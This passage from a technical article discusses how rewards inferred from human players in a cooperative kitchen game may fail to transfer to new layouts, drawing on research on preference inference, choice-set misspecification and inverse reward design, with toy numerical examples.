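| The agent lingers in places that players never visited | The network is extrapolating beyond its training range | Compare the agent's states with the recorded ones, and see whether refitted networks agree |
| The agent goes to where the stove or the onion store used to be | Inputs tied to the old layout | Move one object at a time, and refit without the suspect inputs |
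| The sharing rate is right in the original kitchen but far too high when sharing becomes cheap | One reward fitted to both helpers and non-helpers | Count the players who never share, and fit separate types |

### Mistaken assumptions about how people choose

The first two rows concern the rule that connects a player's reward to her behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call a planner. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, given a suitable planner. For example, a player might want nothing and have a planner that always produces the behaviour we see, or she might want the exact opposite of what she seems to want and always choose the worst option by her own standards.

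Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this. Any full explanation of a person's behaviour contains enough information to work out that behaviour, and the absurd explanations need only the behaviour and a few lines of code, so they are about as short as any explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with an informal argument, that an explanation we would find reasonable is probably longer because it has to describe many specific human biases.

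New kitchens don't always help either. The mildly generous player in the toy model has β = 9.05 and values a cooked onion at 1 and a shared one at 0.27. A reversed player, with β = −9.05 and values of −1 and −0.27, would behave identically whatever the lengths of the routes, because the minus signs cancel in the formula for the log-odds of sharing. Paying a bonus for each shared onion would make the reversed player share less, but only if we assume that she wants the money. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs "normative assumptions" because observation alone can't supply them.

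A transfer test can reasonably make the mild assumption that people usually try to get what they want, but systematic mistakes are a more practical concern. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies the case where the observer is wrong about which options a person considered. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts because the bright packet is the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger packet concludes that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

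They simulated this in four grid worlds containing lava. A simulated person chose the best path from one set of paths, and a robot inferred her reward while assuming she had chosen from a different set. In most runs, the mistake didn't change the robot's decisions enough to matter. The average regret was 0.228 when the robot's set contained all of the person's paths plus a better one. It was 2.059 when the two sets only partly overlapped and the person's set lacked the best path.

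In the partly overlapping case, the person's choice can be the worst path in the robot's set, and the robot then infers the opposite of her real preferences. The average regret of 2.059 comes from only 24 runs, and a single run with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of it, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Freedman and colleagues suggest that assuming too many options is safer than assuming too few.

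Maximum-entropy IRL follows this advice, since Z adds up every possible path. It can still misjudge a newcomer who doesn't think of the bridge. Suppose only 40 per cent of players notice that they can share, and those players share 40 per cent of their onions, so the group shares 16 per cent. With β = 9.05, the players who noticed value a shared onion at 0.82, but a reward fitted to the whole group gives it a value of 0.27. In a new kitchen where nobody can miss the bridge, the fitted reward would predict far too little sharing.

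This could have happened in the kitchen study, because Oliveira and colleagues don't list leaving an onion on the bridge among the skills players had to show before starting. The other chef's calls for help drew attention to the bridge, but some players may not have understood them.

### Rewards in unfamiliar places

The next two rows of the table concern the network and its inputs. The reward network in the kitchen study has a hidden layer of units whose output rises linearly for positive inputs and levels off for negative ones. Far outside the range of the recordings, the reward therefore continues its trend in a straight line.

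Suppose, with invented numbers, that the learned reward rises by 0.05 for each square between the chef and the onion store, because every recorded trace starts at the store and moves away from it. Five squares away, this adds a harmless 0.25. In a large kitchen with a corner 25 squares away, it adds 1.25 at every timestep, and an agent might stand in the corner instead of cooking. Refitting the network from different starting weights should reveal the problem, because the refitted networks would give similar rewards on squares that players visited but different rewards in the corner.

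Inputs that depend on the layout can cause errors even at ordinary distances. Six of the 18 numbers give the chef's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove, with two numbers for each. These objects never move within a single kitchen, so each pair can be calculated from either of the others. If the stove is four squares to the right of the store, "next to the stove" and "four squares to the right of the store" describe the same place, and both fit the training data equally well. When the tester moves only the store, a network that learned the first description sends the chef to the stove, and one that learned the second sends her to an empty part of the floor.

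### One reward for helpers and non-helpers

The fault in the last row can look like success. Suppose that 100 players all have a choice sharpness, β, of 20, which makes them careful. Twenty are helpers who value a shared onion at 1.25, a little more than one they cook themselves, and the other 80 give it no value. When both routes take four steps, the helpers share 78 per cent of their onions and the others less than 1 per cent, so the group shares 16 per cent. A tester who knows β and fits one reward to all the players gets a value of 0.67 for a shared onion, which matches neither the helpers' value nor the others'.

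| Kitchen | What the group does | What the single reward predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Training game | 16% | 16% |
| Sharing route doubled | 3% | 3% |
| Sharing route halved | 21% | 84% |
| Cooking route doubled | 26% | 70% |

The single reward predicts the group's behaviour correctly when the sharing route doubles in length, but is wrong by more than 60 percentage points when the route halves. With the shorter route, the helpers could not share many more onions because they were already sharing most of them, and the other players still had no reason to start. The single reward instead describes an average player with a value of 0.67, who switches from usually cooking to usually sharing. If the tester had built only the kitchen with the longer route, the fitted reward would have passed.

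The tester can detect this mixture before building any new kitchen. If every player handled ten onions and had a 16 per cent chance of sharing each one, about 17 per cent of players would never share, compared with about 75 per cent in the mixed group. Oliveira and colleagues could count the players who never shared in their Round 1 data, where the large standard deviations already suggest a mixture. If the count confirms it, fitting a few types of player, as Bruhin and colleagues did with their Swiss students, would be a better starting point than fitting a single reward for each cultural group.

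### Treating the reward as a clue

These faults are most dangerous when an agent treats its reward as certain. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that an agent should treat the reward a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the setting the designer had in mind. In their example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that crosses lawns and dirt paths to reach a target. She never thinks of lava, so nothing in the reward discourages the robot from driving through it.

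Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the training environment. If r̃ is the written reward and r* the true one,

P(r̃ | r*) ∝ exp(β V(r̃))

Here V(r̃) is the average true reward that an agent pursuing the written reward r̃ would collect in the training environment, and β is how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. The training environment has no lava, so for every r̃, V(r̃) is the same whether the true reward penalises lava or ignores it. Alice's reward therefore leaves the robot as unsure about lava as it was before.

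The exact calculation is difficult because it has to consider every reward Alice might have written. In one of their approximations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues train an agent on the written reward in the training environment, treat its behaviour as β demonstrations and run maximum-entropy IRL on them.

The robot then plans cautiously by drawing a sample of possible true rewards and picking the path with the highest worst-case reward across that sample. In simulated maps where 5 per cent of the squares were lava, this robot avoided lava much more reliably than one that followed the written reward literally, even when it received only 50 numbers describing each square and no label for lava. It did less well when the designer's reward relied on a classifier trained on the other terrain types. The method then had to find a weighted sum of the 50 numbers that reproduced the behaviour based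 on the classifier's labels, and estimate how uncertain that sum was.

The same caution applies to a reward learned from players, because it is uncertain in situations that the recordings from the original kitchen don't cover. In the toy model, suppose an agent can't tell which of the three players it learned from, and the sharing route is half as long as before. Cooking is worth 0.25 per step under all three rewards. Sharing is worth 0.135 under the mildly generous player's reward, 0.45 under the careful player's and −0.5 under the reward of the player who dislikes sharing. A cautious agent never shares, because sharing might be worth −0.5.

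This result also depends on the reference point. If the agent measures each option against sharing, cooking might be 0.20 worse, and the same cautious agent always shares. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and got their best results by measuring against average behaviour in the training environment, which in the toy example favours cooking. They also acknowledge that a cautious robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. In a kitchen, this caution could look like selfishness.

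A tester may therefore learn more from the range of predictions than from a cautious agent. When the sharing route is halved, the three rewards' predictions differ so much that hardly any behaviour could contradict all of them, although it could show which is closest. When both routes double, the predictions agree, so a different sharing rate would be evidence against all three rewards.

Recordings from more kitchens would narrow the range of rewards that fit the players' behaviour. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each environment, then combines these rewards by treating each one as an observation of the same true reward. A tester could combine rewards fitted to separate kitchens in the same way. Because the stove and the onion store would stand in different relative positions in each kitchen, a reward that confused them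 would fit only one kitchen.

The method works only if the set of possible true rewards includes one close to the correct reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used weighted sums of features, and their model of the designer's mistakes does not account for systematic ones. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the possible true rewards need not have the same form as the reward the designer wrote. A tester can therefore keep the learned reward as it is and still consider possibilities it cannot express, such as a player who shares only when she is ahead or only after somebody has helped her.
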